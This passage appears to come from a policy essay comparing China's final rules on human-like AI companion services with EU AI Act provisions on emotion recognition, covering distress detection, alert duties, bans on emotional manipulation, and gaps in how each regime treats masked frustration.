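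If a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must generate calming content and encourage her to seek help. If it detects a threat to her life, such as an intention to harm herself, it must intervene and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact. If she shows signs of excessive dependence, it must remind her that she is talking to an AI.

The final rules are narrower than the draft, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published on 27 December 2025. Mayer Brown (2026) says the draft applied to services that simulate human personality, engage in "emotional interaction with humans", or both. The final rules require the emotional interaction to be ongoing, and exclude customer-service, work-assistant and education services that don't provide such interaction. A customer-service bot with a name and a sympathetic manner might have fallen under the draft, but the final rules probably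 don't cover it unless it also provides ongoing emotional interaction.

The duty to monitor users changed too. The draft told providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to have a person take over the conversation if someone explicitly raised suicide. The final rules, as Latham & Watkins describe them, require providers to identify safety risks and respond to extreme emotions and threats to life. Providers would still have to check everyone's conversations in some way to find the few users in extreme distress, even though the final version sounds less intrusive.

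The duty to contact someone might also encourage masking. A teenager who knows that the app may alert her parents could decide to tell it that she is just tired. The provider would then have to infer her distress from weaker evidence, or accept that it will not detect it. An alert may well be worth this risk when a user is in immediate danger, but the risk is a reason to keep the threshold for alerts high.

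The rules address manipulation more directly than detection. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists prohibited practices, including inducing emotional dependency and emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions. A companion app that used a lonely man's sadness to sell him an expensive subscription could break that rule. Where no other law sets a penalty, the largest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, and applies only if a violation endangers life and health and causes harm. That is small compared with the fines in the EU's AI Act, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

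Neither set of rules has much to say about ordinary masked frustration.

| Who is hiding frustration | European Union | China's rules on human-like AI |
|---|---|---|
| An airline customer typing to a chatbot | The emotion recognition rules don't apply to inferences from her words, but data protection law does | Don't apply to ordinary customer service |
| An airline customer on the phone | The airline may analyse her voice but must tell her | Don't apply to ordinary customer service |
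| A call-centre agent whose employer analyses her voice | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Probably don't apply to a company's internal systems |
| Someone typing to a companion app | No specific duty to detect it, but data protection law applies | Apply to the app, but everyday frustration is not an extreme emotion |

The EU treats the first two rows differently, which is hard to defend. If the customer says "no worries" in a tired voice and software analyses the tone, the airline has to tell her. If she types the same words and a language model infers the same annoyance from the conversation, the AI Act doesn't require the airline to tell her. Yet the transcript also records what annoyed her, so it may reveal more than her voice would. Requiring companies to tell people about inferences from text as well would remove the inconsistency without banning anything, although people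 may soon stop reading a notice that appears in every chat.
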